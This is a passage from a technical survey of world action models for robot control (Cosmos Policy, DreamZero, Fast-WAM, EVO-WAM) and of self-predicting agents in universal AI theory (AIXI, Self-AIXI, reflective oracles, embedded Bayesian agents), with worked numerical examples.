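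Let $o$ be the current observation, $\ell$ an instruction such as "put the candy in the bag", $v$ the future observations, and $a$ a chunk, meaning a short plan that covers the same few seconds. A world action model learns the joint distribution

$$p(v, a \mid o, \ell).$$

An ordinary world model can't generate actions, because it needs an action as input. *From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) therefore classifies a world action model as a policy, whereas a world model needs a planner or controller to run a robot.

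The main attraction of these models is that they can learn from video, which is plentiful, while recordings of robot actions are expensive. Developers therefore usually start from a network that can already generate video. *ZimaBlue* (2026) measured the benefit on tasks absent from the training data. With 300 hours of recordings from the target robot, the model succeeded in 36.1% of trials. Adding recordings from other robots raised this to 46.1%, and adding 120,000 hours of video, much of it filmed by people from a first-person view, raised it to 77.8%.

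### Four designs

The chain rule of probability splits the joint distribution in either order:

$$p(v,a\mid o,\ell) = p(v\mid o,\ell)\,p(a\mid o,v,\ell) = p(a\mid o,\ell)\,p(v\mid o,a,\ell).$$

The first product predicts a future and then finds the actions that would lead to it. The second is a policy followed by a world model. Designers have built on both, and on two variations:

| Design | What the network computes | Where the executed action comes from |
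|---|---|---|
| Future first | $p(v\mid o,\ell)\,p(a\mid o,v,\ell)$ | Inferred from the predicted video |
| Both together | $p(v,a\mid o,\ell)$ | Generated alongside the video |
| Candidates | $p(a\mid o,\ell)\,p(v\mid o,a,\ell)\,p(V\mid o,a,v,\ell)$ | The candidate with the highest value $V$ |
| Training signal only | $p(v\mid o,\ell)\,p(a\mid o,\ell)$ | Generated from the current observation |

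In the future-first design, a video generator predicts future observations, and an inverse dynamics model infers which actions lead from one observation to another. Developers can train the generator on ordinary video and need robot recordings only for the inverse dynamics model. However, Zhang and colleagues point out that any mistake in the video carries over to the actions.

DreamZero, a 14-billion-parameter system by Ye and colleagues, generates video and actions together. Both start as random noise, which the network removes from them in the same steps. After each chunk, DreamZero replaces its predicted frames with the ones the cameras recorded, which stops errors from building up. It produces about seven chunks a second. In new environments and on new tasks, it made more than twice as much progress as the best vision-language-action models, which map images and instructions directly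 to actions.

*Fast-WAM* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses future prediction only as a training signal. The network learns to predict video and actions from shared features, but the part that generates actions can't access the predicted future. This amounts to treating the future video $v$ and the actions $a$ as independent given the current observation, although what the cameras will show depends on what the arm does. The error is harmless when the robot never uses the video, but one can't use such a model to assess controllability.

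### Imagining a future is not yet planning

Yuan, Dong and colleagues write the future-first design as an average over imagined futures:

$$p(a\mid o,\ell) = \int p(v\mid o,\ell)\,p(a\mid o,v,\ell)\,dv.$$

The left-hand side is plain imitation. If the networks were perfect, a robot that predicted a future and acted on it would behave exactly like one that copied its demonstrators directly.

Suppose the courier robot learns from drivers who take the corridor 80% of the time, and each route has the same chance of success as in the first section. The drivers then arrive on time in 42% of trips. If the robot imagines arriving on time, it infers the corridor with probability 0.57, and if it imagines arriving late, with probability 0.97. Averaged over both futures, it takes the corridor 80% of the time, as the drivers do.

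Planning requires a way to favour good futures. If the robot discards every imagined future in which it arrives late, its probability of taking the yard rises from 0.20 to 0.43, which is the posterior probability of that action given an on-time arrival. Return-conditioned models also condition on good outcomes, and can therefore favour actions that were followed by good outcomes only through luck. If the robot instead samples eight routes and keeps the one with the best predicted chance of success, it takes the yard unless all eight samples are the corridor, so its probability of taking the yard is $1-0.8^8 \approx 0.83$.

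### A control step in Cosmos Policy

*Cosmos Policy* (2026) describes a robot controller from NVIDIA and Stanford that can select actions in this way. Its developers started with a video generator that represents each image as a block of numbers called a latent frame. They put joint angles, actions and values into extra frames of the same size, in the order state, action, future state, value. The network learns to fill in whichever frames are missing. It acts as a policy when given only the state, and as a world model when given the state and an action. When given the future state as well, it estimates the value.

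For planning, the developers use two copies of the network. One proposes actions, and the other, which they retrained on recordings of robots succeeding and failing, judges them. On a robot with two arms, a control step works as follows:

1. The first copy receives images from three cameras, the joint angles and the instruction. It samples several candidate chunks of 50 actions, each lasting two seconds.
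2. For each candidate, the second copy predicts the camera images and joint angles at the end of the chunk. It makes three such predictions.
3. It estimates the value of each predicted future five times, which gives 15 values per candidate. The value is the expected final score of the attempt, discounted for time.
4. The system checks whether most of the 15 values indicate success or failure, then averages only the values in that majority.
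5. The robot executes the whole chunk with the highest score and starts again.

This takes about five seconds of computation for two seconds of movement. The robot doesn't replan after the first action, as it would in standard MPC, because that would take even longer.

The majority rule protects against stray estimates, but it can also hide risk. Suppose nine of a candidate's 15 values are 0.8 and the other six are 0.1. The rule scores the candidate at 0.8, although its average is 0.52, so the robot chooses it over a candidate whose 15 values are all 0.7. If the low values reflect a real chance of dropping the candy, the robot has chosen the worse candidate.

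The values also depend on the assumption that the policies in the recordings take over after the chunk, which is the same false self-prediction that Ye and Elsheikh found in other planners.

### Results with and without planning

Without planning, Cosmos Policy succeeded in 98.5% of trials on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for one arm, and in 67.1% on RoboCasa, which simulates kitchen tasks. On four real tasks with two arms, it completed 93.6% of the work on average. Learning to predict futures and values improved the policy even when the robot did not use those predictions, since removing them as training targets lowered success on LIBERO by 1.5 percentage points.

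The developers tested planning from difficult starting positions on the two hardest real tasks, putting candies in a bowl and putting a candy in a resealable bag. Planning raised the average score by 12.5 points. The second copy had learned from 648 recorded attempts that the policy without planning never trained on, so the gain comes from search and extra experience together. A version that had the same recordings but scored actions directly, without predicting the future, did worse, which suggests that the predicted futures helped.

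The extra recordings were necessary because the original model had been trained only on successful demonstrations of these tasks, so it could fail to predict that the robot would lose its grip on the bag's slider. A planner that uses a world model trained without failures can overestimate an action's chance of success, because the model may predict success even for a careless action.

These results show some planning, but later work suggests that the system often fails to identify its best candidate action. *How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?* (2026) found that Cosmos Policy's predicted futures contain information useful for ranking candidate actions. Yet its value estimate had a correlation of only 0.01 with the ranking, compared with 0.11 for a readout of the network's internal value representation. Training mainly teaches the network to distinguish good situations from bad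 ones, because those differences in value are much larger than the differences between actions in the same situation. For example, an open bag is worth far more than a closed one, while two ways of reaching for the slider may be worth almost the same.

Other selection methods have similar trouble. *Beyond Visual Quality* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared practical selectors with an oracle that always picked the sampled action with the best real outcome. Selecting by scores for visual quality, physical consistency and task progress recovered little of the oracle's advantage, and using a learned value gave a small gain. *World-Coherent Decoding* (2026) found that sampling more candidates helped only when there was a reliable way to choose among them.

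A deeper search doesn't remove this problem. *FLEX-WAM* (2026) runs a tree search of up to 600 iterations inside a world action model and reports 80% success on a puzzle benchmark. But a plan counts as a success if its imagined final state reaches the goal, and the paper leaves execution on a real robot to future work. The result demonstrates planning inside the model but doesn't show how often the successful plans would also work on a real robot.

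### Does imagining the future at run time help?

Generating video is slow, so researchers have tested whether robots need it once training is over. Yuan, Dong and colleagues trained four versions of one system. The table gives success rates on LIBERO and on RoboTwin, a set of simulated two-arm tasks:

| Version | RoboTwin | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM (no future at run time) | 91.8% | 97.6% |
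| Future and actions together | 90.6% | 98.5% |
| Future first | 91.3% | 98.0% |
| No video prediction in training | 83.8% | 93.5% |

Most of the gain came from training on video and actions jointly. Predicting the future at run time made little difference, and the version that predicted the future first took 810 milliseconds per chunk, compared with 190 for Fast-WAM. On a real towel-folding task, the version without video training succeeded only 10% of the time. These results suggest that video prediction helped by giving the network better features for imitating its demonstrators, and that the robot did not need to look ahead.

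But the test tasks closely resembled the training tasks. In September 2026, Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*, repeated the comparison under harder conditions. Their two main versions had the same backbone, data and training budget, and differed only in whether the action part could access the future part. On familiar LIBERO tasks they were almost equal, at 97.75% with a future and 96.85% without. The table shows what happened when conditions changed, and includes Simple-WAM, a third design:

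| Test | Future generated | No future | Simple-WAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed cameras, lighting, layouts and so on | 67.7% | 53.8% | 79.5% |
| Only 10 demonstrations per task | 97.0% | 88.5% | 97.2% |
| New tasks | 6.3% | 2.1% | 10.1% |
| New tasks, after training on video of them | 69.9% | 5.9% | 73.6% |

The videos in the last row did not record the actions. The version that predicted a future could still learn from them what the task should look like and use its knowledge of other tasks to find the movements, while the version without a future gained almost nothing. This is useful, but it is still imitation, because the robot reproduces a course of events it has seen instead of comparing alternatives.

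The network normally turns noise into video in ten steps. Zhou, Ni and colleagues then stopped it after one step, when its input for the future video was still pure noise, and let the action part use the network's internal features from that step. On one group of LIBERO tasks, this beat the version without future video by 8 to 90 points, depending on the test. Running the other nine steps changed the results by less than two points. Simple-WAM, which is built around that single step, takes 75 milliseconds per chunk, compared with 287 for full generation.

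If one step over noise is enough, the robot can't be choosing among detailed futures. *iWAM* (Kapoor, Mark and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a standard generator of this kind, the best estimate after one step is the average of all possible futures. The action part is therefore probably working from a blurred expectation of what comes next.

Averaging works poorly when a task can be done in several ways, as with the plan that steered between two routes and into the obstacle. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of a gripper that can grasp a pair of tongs by the arms or the hinge. Their system relies on each sample of noise corresponding to one particular future. In training, it finds the noise that would have produced the demonstrated future and takes features from a single step from that noise, so the features match the demonstrated actions. At run time, it starts from random noise,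 which commits it to one future without generating the video.

Kapoor and colleagues trained their system on DROID, a collection of 95,000 varied recordings from 564 scenes, and tested it on new tasks. In simulation, it succeeded in 93.3% of trials, compared with 96.7% for a future-first system that generated the video and 9.2% for Fast-WAM. On a real robot, the rates were 85.0%, 80.0% and 13.3%, respectively. When the researchers drew the noise at random during training, the system did equally well on variants of LIBERO but fitted DROID much worse. One explanation is that LIBERO tasks usually have one obvious solution, so an average future is good enough.

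*Motion Chain of Thought* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reaches 80.3% on the test with changed cameras and lighting without generating any future at run time. Its network still computes features that it has learned to use for predicting the next state and passes them to the action part, so the result conflicts less directly with the others than it appears to. Its backbone also differs from Simple-WAM's, so the two scores aren't a controlled comparison. The experiments together suggest that a robot in an unfamiliar situation benefits from some representation of what is about to happen, but not from predicting it in detail. None of these designs compares one future with another, so better generalisation is not evidence of planning.

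### Whose actions the model predicts

The action output of a newly trained world action model is closest to an action posterior, one of the three action distributions in the first section. It estimates how a demonstrator would act given the instruction and, usually, given that the attempt succeeds, since developers often remove failed demonstrations. It isn't a self-model, because the model learned it from demonstrators' behaviour rather than its own.

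The same output can play different roles depending on how the robot chooses its actions. If the robot draws its actions directly from the output, the output is also its policy and correctly forecasts the next chunk. If a selector chooses among samples, the output serves only as the action prior for a search. In the courier example, the output gives the yard a probability of 0.20, although the robot takes it 83% of the time.

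The predicted video can be wrong even when the model correctly predicts the robot's actions. The video shows what tends to happen when a skilled person does the task, so the model may predict a successful grasp while generating actions that miss.

### Training on imagined success

*EVO-WAM* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a world action model on its own imagined attempts at new tasks. The model receives a starting image and an instruction, then generates video and actions chunk by chunk, using its own predictions as the next input. A vision-language model checks whether the video shows the task completed. An inverse dynamics model then infers actions from the video and rejects the attempt if these differ too much from the generated actions. The world action model trains on the accepted attempts and its original data, and the cycle repeats.

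If the model learned only from accepted attempts, its new distribution would be

$$p_{\text{new}}(v,a\mid o,\ell) \propto p_{\text{old}}(v,a\mid o,\ell)\;p(\text{accepted}\mid v,a).$$

This is a posterior over actions whose prior is the model's own earlier output instead of the demonstrators' behaviour. It is conditioned on acceptance instead of the optimality variable.

Four rounds of self-training raised the average success of a model called Cosmos3 on seven new simulated tasks from 26.9% to 68.0%. In scenes not used for self-training, it reached 70.4%, compared with 24.9% for ordinary training. Success on the original tasks fell by only one percentage point. On three real tasks with ten trials each, success rose from 20.0% to 76.7%. Another model, DreamZero, improved less, from 28.5% to 46.4% in simulation. It made almost no progress on stacking blocks, perhaps because its predicted videos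 rarely showed a good attempt.

EVO-WAM's success rate fell from 68.0% to 43.7% when only the vision-language model judged the attempts, because many convincing videos came with actions that didn't match them. Neither of EVO-WAM's own checks tests whether objects would respond as the video shows, so an imagined attempt can pass by luck or because of an error in the world model. This probably lowered success only slightly on these tasks, since the rate reached just 72.7% when a simulator executed the actions and kept those that worked.

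It could do more harm elsewhere. Suppose the courier robot imagines trips in repeated rounds and trains only on the trips from the latest round that arrive on time. With accurate predictions, four rounds reduce its probability of taking the corridor from 0.80 to 0.05. If its world model wrongly predicts that the corridor is always clear, the probability rises to 0.86, and the robot makes no real trips that could correct the error. Russo's guarantee doesn't apply because it requires success that actually occurs.

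Repeated self-training can also narrow the model's training data. When Zhou, Wu and colleagues combined the original data with only the latest round's accepted attempts, success peaked at 60.5% in the second round and fell to 53.6% by the fourth. Keeping the accepted attempts from every round avoided most of this decline. These attempts were still ones the model had generated and accepted itself, so the training data included none of the robot's real attempts at the new tasks.

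## Agents that learn a model of their own policy

Whereas a world action model learns to predict its demonstrators, the agents in this section learn to predict themselves from a record of their own actions, and use those predictions when they plan. Much of what researchers have proved about them comes from the theory of universal artificial intelligence, which studies ideal learners with unlimited computation.

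The standard agent in this theory is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI gives every computable environment a prior weight, which is usually larger if a short program can describe the environment. Each percept (an observation and a reward) raises the weight of the environments that gave it a high probability. AIXI's world model is the weighted average of all the environments' predictions, a Bayesian mixture written $\xi$. AIXI then searches all possible sequences of actions and percepts for the action with the highest expected reward. No program can do this exactly. AIXI is also optimal only by the standard of its own prior. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proves that an AIXI agent built on one universal prior can score close to zero when the environments are weighted by a different one.

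### A self-model in place of search

Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, proposed a variant called Self-AIXI. It keeps the mixture over environments and adds a mixture over policies, $\zeta$, which is a self-model. After each of its own actions, the agent raises the weight of the policies that had made that action probable. The two agents value an action $a$ after a history $h$ as follows:

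$$\text{AIXI: } Q(h,a) = \sum_e \xi(e\mid h,a)\Big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(hae,a')\Big],$$

$$\text{Self-AIXI: } Q(h,a) = \sum_e \xi(e\mid h,a)\Big[r + \gamma \sum_{a'} \zeta(a'\mid hae)\,Q(hae,a')\Big].$$

Here $e$ is the next percept, $r$ is the reward it contains and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. AIXI assumes that it will take the best action at every later step, while Self-AIXI assumes that it will act as its self-model predicts. Both take the action with the highest value.

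Suppose an agent can accept a reward of 0.5 or enter a room with two levers, where the green lever gives a reward of 1 and the red one gives nothing. The agent knows all this and considers only the current round's reward. Its self-model assigns weight 0.1 to the hypothesis that it always pulls green in the room, and 0.9 to the hypothesis that it tosses a coin to choose a lever.

AIXI values the room at 1 from the start. Self-AIXI predicts that it will pull green with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, so it values the room at 0.55. That beats 0.5, and it goes in. Once inside, it compares 1 with 0 and pulls green, which is better than its self-model predicted. The self-model then learns from this action:

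| Earlier visits to the room | Predicted chance of green, and value of the room |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.996 |

In a longer task, when the agent improves a late decision, its self-model learns to predict the better action, which raises the value of the earlier actions that lead there. Repeated one-step improvements therefore replace a search over action sequences. In a task with ten decisions, each between two actions, AIXI would have to compare 1,024 action sequences even in a world without chance, while Self-AIXI compares two values at each decision. Self-AIXI still has to average over possible futures to get those values, but it can estimate an average from samples.

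Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, found a mistake in one of Catt and colleagues' formulas for these values. The formula uses the policies' weights from before the agent updates on the action it is considering. Suppose the agent gives equal probability to two policies: a cautious one that stays out of the room but would pull red if it were inside, and a bold one that enters and pulls green. Only the bold policy enters, so the room is worth 1 if the agent updates on its own action and 0.5 if it doesn't. Wyeth and colleagues conclude that Catt and colleagues probably intended the updated version, which agrees with the rest of the Catt paper. In that version, the agent's action is evidence about what it will do next but not about the environment, because Self-AIXI changes the weights of environments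 only when a percept arrives.

### What convergence requires

Catt and colleagues argue that Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI. If $V^*$ is the value of the best policy under the mixture $\xi$, and $V^{S}$ the value of Self-AIXI's policy, their claim is that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(h_t) - V^{S}(h_t)\big] \to 0$$

as the history $h_t$ grows. Their argument starts with learning. If the agent's true policy has a positive prior weight, the self-model's predictions approach the agent's real behaviour on the histories it actually produces. In the example, the prior weight of 0.1 limits the self-model's total loss, compared with perfect prediction, to $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits over any number of visits. If "always green" had a weight of zero, the self-model would lose one bit on every visit and predict a coin toss for ever.

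Once the self-model is accurate, the agent's one-step choice no longer improves on the behaviour the self-model predicts. A policy is optimal if no single change of action could improve it in any situation. This argument for optimality requires the true policy to be among the agent's hypotheses, which is called the grain of truth condition. It also requires that no improvement be possible in situations the agent never visits, which the proof does not establish.

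### Why a grain of truth is hard to secure

The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer introduced the condition in 1993 for games in which players learn to predict one another. The condition is difficult for a self-predicting agent to meet because its policy depends on its hypotheses. Adding the policy to its list of hypotheses changes the mixture $\zeta$ and therefore the values the agent computes, which may change the policy.

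A list of all computable policies doesn't solve this. No program can compute the universal mixture over them, so an agent that consults the mixture follows a policy that may not be on the list. Smaller classes can work. Wyeth and colleagues describe an example from Kalai and Lehrer based on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better in any single round by defecting than by cooperating. The class contains the policies that cooperate until a chosen step, or until someone defects, and defect from then on. One of these policies is a best response whatever weights a player gives them. But the class covers only this game, and a player who uses it must already know the rules.

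Self-reference also creates a paradox. Suppose a program queries a perfect predictor about whether the program's probability of outputting A is above one half. The program then outputs B if the answer is yes and A if it is no, so either definite answer is false.

A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that avoids the paradox by randomising. It answers questions of the form "does this program, given this input, output A with a probability above $p$?" It must answer correctly when the true probability is above or below $p$, but it may answer at random when the two are equal. If it answers "yes" to the contrary program half the time, the program outputs A with a probability of exactly one half, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random. Wyeth and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem to show that one oracle can answer every such question consistently, even when the programs can consult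 the oracle about themselves. If a program might run for ever without an output, the oracle divides the missing probability among the possible outputs.

A program with access to the oracle can find a probability by repeated halving. It tests whether the probability is above 0.5, then whether it is above 0.25 or 0.75, depending on the first answer. After ten queries, it has an interval about 0.001 wide. This lets it compute a mixture over all policies that such programs can follow, then the value of each action under that mixture. The mixture includes the agent's own policy because the agent is also a program with access to the oracle. When two actions have equal values, the program can't confirm the tie in finitely many steps, so the construction lets the oracle's random answers determine the choice.

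*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) first used reflective oracles in this way, for agents that explore by Thompson sampling. Wyeth and colleagues corrected and extended the construction, and proved that it gives Self-AIXI the grain of truth that Catt and colleagues had assumed. The agent's environment can use the same oracle, so it may contain other agents of the same kind. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify assuming that separate players all share one oracle, but think it sensible for an agent to use a single oracle to predict both itself and the world.

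### The gap in the proof

A grain of truth does not guarantee that Self-AIXI acts optimally. If the sure reward in the lever example is 0.6 instead of 0.5, Self-AIXI stays out of the room because it expects only 0.55 from entering. It never observes itself pulling green, so its self-model never changes and it accepts 0.6 in every round. This happens even though it would pull green if it went in, its hypotheses include "always green", and its world model is perfect. It is wrong only about what it would do, so it treats an outcome it fully controls as close to a coin toss.

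Catt and colleagues excluded such cases by assuming that the policy is "sensible off-policy". Let $\Delta$ be how far the expected reward falls short of the optimum. The assumption is that at late enough times

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a \sum_e \xi(e\mid h,a)\,\Delta(hae)\Big] \le (1+\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(hae)\big],$$

for some $\alpha$ with $1+\alpha < 1/\gamma$. The right-hand side uses the actions the agent actually takes, and the left-hand side uses whichever action leads to the largest shortfall. In the lever example, the predicted shortfall inside the room is 1 − 0.55 = 0.45. There is none after the agent accepts the sure reward, so the condition would require 0.45 to be at most zero.

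Catt and colleagues conjectured that their agent meets the condition except in some exotic cases. Wyeth and colleagues observed that no one had shown this for any combination of policies and environments. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proves that convergence can fail with the universal priors the theory normally uses. Planning a few more steps ahead doesn't guarantee convergence, because for any fixed number of steps, there is some computable environment and some choice of the reference machine that sets the prior for which the agent doesn't converge to the optimal planner.

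### Repair by random exploration

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) credits *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) with pointing out that the original proof makes unjustified assumptions. Kim and Lee repair the proof by changing the agent so that it picks a random action with a small probability $\tau$ and otherwise takes the action with the highest value.

Suppose $\tau$ is 0.1 in the lever example with a sure reward of 0.6. The agent enters the room by accident in 5% of rounds and, once there, pulls green with probability 0.95. Its self-model must include this slightly random policy in place of "always green". If that policy starts with a weight of 0.1, the predicted chance of green is 0.545 at first, 0.58 after one green pull and 0.63 after two. The prediction is then above 0.6, so the agent starts entering on purpose. Two accidental visits take 40 rounds on average, and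 an accidental red pull can delay the switch, but accidental visits keep happening, so the self-model eventually becomes accurate.

The general proof uses a lower bound on the probability of any action sequence. If there are $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions, the exploring agent takes each with probability at least $\tau/|\mathcal{A}|$, so any particular sequence of $m$ actions has probability at least $(\tau/|\mathcal{A}|)^m$. A self-model can't be very accurate overall and badly wrong about a sequence that keeps a fixed chance of occurring, so its predictions must also become accurate for hypothetical futures up to any given length. Discounting makes everything beyond some length negligible. Kim and Lee no longer need the off-policy condition, but they still assume a grain of truth, which reflective oracles can supply.

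The repaired agent comes within a margin $\varepsilon$ of the optimum that depends on the exploration rate. In the lever example, it settles at an average of 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.93, because it keeps making random choices after it has nothing left to learn. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* relies instead on the randomness of Thompson sampling, and Catt and colleagues list a version of Self-AIXI that uses it as future work.

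The guarantee is asymptotic and can imply little about a realistic lifetime. Kim and Lee give explicit settings for a related agent, AIQI. With two actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and a margin of 0.1, their theorem requires an exploration rate of at most 0.001 and an argument about futures 39 steps long. The lower bound on the probability of one such sequence is less than $10^{-128}$.

The guarantee also compares the agent with the best policy from its current situation. If a random action has destroyed the courier robot, no policy can do better from then on, so the robot counts as optimal. Catt and colleagues cite a proof that agents meeting the strictest standards of this kind are certain to die eventually in environments where death is possible. They say that AIXI doesn't meet those standards.

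AIQI predicts the return that will follow each action and usually takes the action with the highest predicted return. It has no world model and no explicit model of its policy, but Kim and Lee still have to assume a grain of truth, because the return depends on what the agent does later. If AIQI learns from a history that another policy produced, it learns to predict the return of each action when that policy chooses the later actions. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can then remain well below optimal performance in cases where AIXI would reach it.

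### One mixture for actions and percepts

AIXI and Self-AIXI both treat the agent as separate from its environment. *Embedded Agency* (2019) objects that a real agent is part of the world it models, is made of parts that the world can change, and has to fit its models inside that world. An apparently simple response is to stop separating policy from environment and predict the whole history of actions and percepts with one universal mixture. Wyeth and Hutter analyse such an agent, which they call joint AIXI, in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

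Each hypothesis is now a program that generates both the agent's actions and its percepts. If program $i$ has prior weight $w_i$ and gives the history $h$ and the next action $a$ a joint probability of $\nu_i(h,a)$, its weight after that action is

$$w_i(h,a) = \frac{w_i\,\nu_i(h,a)}{\sum_j w_j\,\nu_j(h,a)}.$$

The agent's own action therefore shifts its beliefs about the world. Suppose a courier robot gives equal weight to two programs. In one, the robot takes the corridor 90% of the time and the lift works 90% of the time. In the other, both figures are 10%. When the robot takes the corridor, its probability that the lift works rises from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. This update is reasonable if a weak power supply affects both the lift and the robot's choice of route. If the choice is unconnected to the lift, the update is the same self-delusion as in the prize-or-frog problem.

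The four agents below differ in which beliefs they change because of their own actions:

| Agent | Hypotheses | Beliefs that its own actions change |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Environments | None |
| Self-AIXI | Environments and policies, weighted separately | What it will do |
| Joint AIXI | Programs for whole histories | What it will do and what the world is like |
| Ortega's agent | Programs for whole histories | None |

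*Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (Ortega, 2026) also uses one universal mixture over histories, but treats the agent's own actions as interventions, so a program gains weight only by predicting percepts well. The agent acts by Thompson sampling over these programs. Wyeth and Hutter prove that a mixture with the same updating rule gives every percept sequence at least as much probability, up to a constant factor, as either AIXI's mixture or joint AIXI's.

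### Actions from outside the hypothesis class

A universal mixture learns well when some program in its class generated the data. Joint AIXI's own actions break this condition. Its class contains programs whose probabilities a computer can approximate from below, but choosing the best action requires a search over the predictions of the whole mixture, which none of those programs can perform. Even if the percepts come from a simple program in the class, the actions come from a process outside it, so the mixture is not guaranteed to predict them. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions.

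In about the simplest environment possible, the agent outputs 0 or 1 and the percept is a copy of that digit. AIXI's mixture learns to predict the copy whatever the agent does, because the copying environment has a fixed positive weight and always predicts correctly. Joint AIXI's mixture can fail to learn this. For some infinite action sequences, the probability it gives to the correct copy doesn't converge to 1, and the probability it gives to the entire run of percepts falls to zero.

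Some programs in the class stop producing symbols, so the mixture's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1. If the agent divides them by their sum at every step, it does learn the copying environment, and any other deterministic computable environment, for every sequence of actions. In the copying example, the missing probability must therefore go to the possibility that the history ends, not to the wrong digit. It is not known whether this correction also works when percepts depend on chance, but Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely.

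The harmful sequences exist, but no one has shown that joint AIXI would ever choose one. Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether the agent does well in reasonable environments.

Reflective oracles remove the mismatch, because an agent that uses one belongs to the same class as its hypotheses. The agent can still treat its actions as evidence about the world, but its hypotheses now include the process that produces those actions. In an online discussion of *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Wyeth said that two groups had independently arrived at the idea of a joint distribution with a grain of truth.

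### What carries over to programs that can run

Neither AIXI nor Self-AIXI can run on a computer, and a reflective oracle is only slightly more practical. Wyeth and colleagues show that a program can approximate a suitable oracle ever more closely, but the program can't compute how close the approximation is at any given moment.

The learning argument doesn't depend on these idealisations, because any Bayesian self-model that gives positive weight to the agent's true policy has a limited total loss, even with only two hypotheses, as in the lever example. This guarantee doesn't extend to neural networks. Catt and colleagues expect an agent to perform well if its hypotheses include a policy close to the optimal one, but leave the detailed analysis to future work.

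The same failure to explore can occur in computable systems, since the lever example needs only one room and simple arithmetic. Any system that values actions by predicting its own later behaviour can avoid a situation because it underestimates how well it would act there. Random exploration helps a computable system for the same reason it helps the ideal one.

The proof about the copying environment doesn't carry over in the same way to a computable agent in a computable environment, because some program in the universal class generates the history they produce. But practical predictors have much smaller classes, so a similar mismatch can occur, for example if the network that proposes actions in Cosmos Policy can't represent the selection step that follows.

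Catt and colleagues tested a computable approximation on five small problems. Their baseline was an existing approximation of AIXI that simulates possible futures in a search tree and continues each simulation with random actions. The self-modelling version replaced those random actions with predictions of its own behaviour. Each agent had 500 simulations per decision and one run of 10,000 steps. The table gives the average reward per step over the last 2,000:

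| Problem | Random continuation | Self-predicted continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | −1.00 | 1.08 |
| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.50 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Kuhn poker | 1.98 | 1.93 |
| Biased rock, paper, scissors | 0.17 | 0.22 |

Catt and colleagues found no significant difference on the last two problems, which were easier. The gains on the other three are large, but each comes from a single run. Both agents took random actions, 20% of the time at first and about 2% by step 2,300, so the tests included the kind of exploration that the original theory lacked. Because both agents kept the tree search, the results support using a self-model to guide search, but they don't test Self-AIXI's proposal to do without search.

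## When one's own choice is evidence about other agents

Joint AIXI treats its own actions as evidence about the world, which can lead it to infer connections that don't exist. In November 2025, Meulemans and colleagues defended this way of reasoning in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* for agents that share their world with similar agents. If two robots run the same program, what one does is good evidence of what the other will do.

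### One model for the agent and its world

Meulemans and colleagues call their agents embedded Bayesian agents. Each hypothesis is a universe $\lambda$ that generates the agent's actions as well as its percepts, as in joint AIXI. The percepts can include what other agents do. A single weighted average over universes, $\rho$, gives the agent both a self-model and an environment model:

$$\rho(a\mid h)=\sum_\lambda w(\lambda\mid h)\,\lambda(a\mid h), \qquad \rho(e\mid h,a)=\sum_\lambda w(\lambda\mid h,a)\,\lambda(e\mid h,a).$$

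Here $h$ is the history, $a$ the agent's next action, $e$ the percept that follows, and $w$ the weight of each universe. The agent's action therefore changes its beliefs about the world, and its observations of the world can also change its predictions of its own actions. For example, if the agent sees another robot behave cautiously, it may come to expect more caution from itself.

The agent plans by looking for the policy with the highest expected reward under the environment model. It doesn't use the self-model's forecast to do this, but a second version uses that forecast for later steps, as Self-AIXI does.

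### Evidential and causal decision theory

Evidential decision theory values an action by the outcome to expect given that the agent takes it. Causal decision theory values an action by the outcome to expect if the agent intervenes to set it. If $U(a,o)$ is the value of outcome $o$ after action $a$, the two theories choose the action with the highest

$$V_{\text{evidential}}(a)=\sum_o P(o\mid a)\,U(a,o), \qquad V_{\text{causal}}(a)=\sum_o P(o\mid do(a))\,U(a,o).$$

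The sprinkler example shows why the causal rule is appealing. Rain is less common on days when the sprinkler runs, so a farmer who applied the evidential rule to the records would run the sprinkler to keep the rain away, a mistake the causal rule avoids.

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) found two natural ways to extend evidential decision theory, and one to extend causal decision theory, to agents that alternate between acting and observing. Embedded Bayesian agents use the evidential extension that conditions on each action as the agent takes it. Wyeth and Hutter, whose joint AIXI uses the same rule, call it arguably short-sighted because the agent predicts its next percept without considering the actions it intends to take later.

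Meulemans and colleagues give two reasons for choosing the evidential rule. It allows ways of reaching cooperation that the causal rule excludes, and it suits current sequence models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily support interventions. The second reason is only a matter of convenience. Ortega and colleagues started from the same fact about sequence models and concluded that the models need to learn the difference between conditioning on an action and intervening.

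### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two courier robots run identical software, and each must decide whether to share its map of the day's crowds or keep it private. They choose at the same time and can't communicate. The table gives the reward of the robot whose choice is on the left:

| | Other shares | Other keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Share (cooperate) | 3 | 0 |
| Keep (defect) | 5 | 1 |

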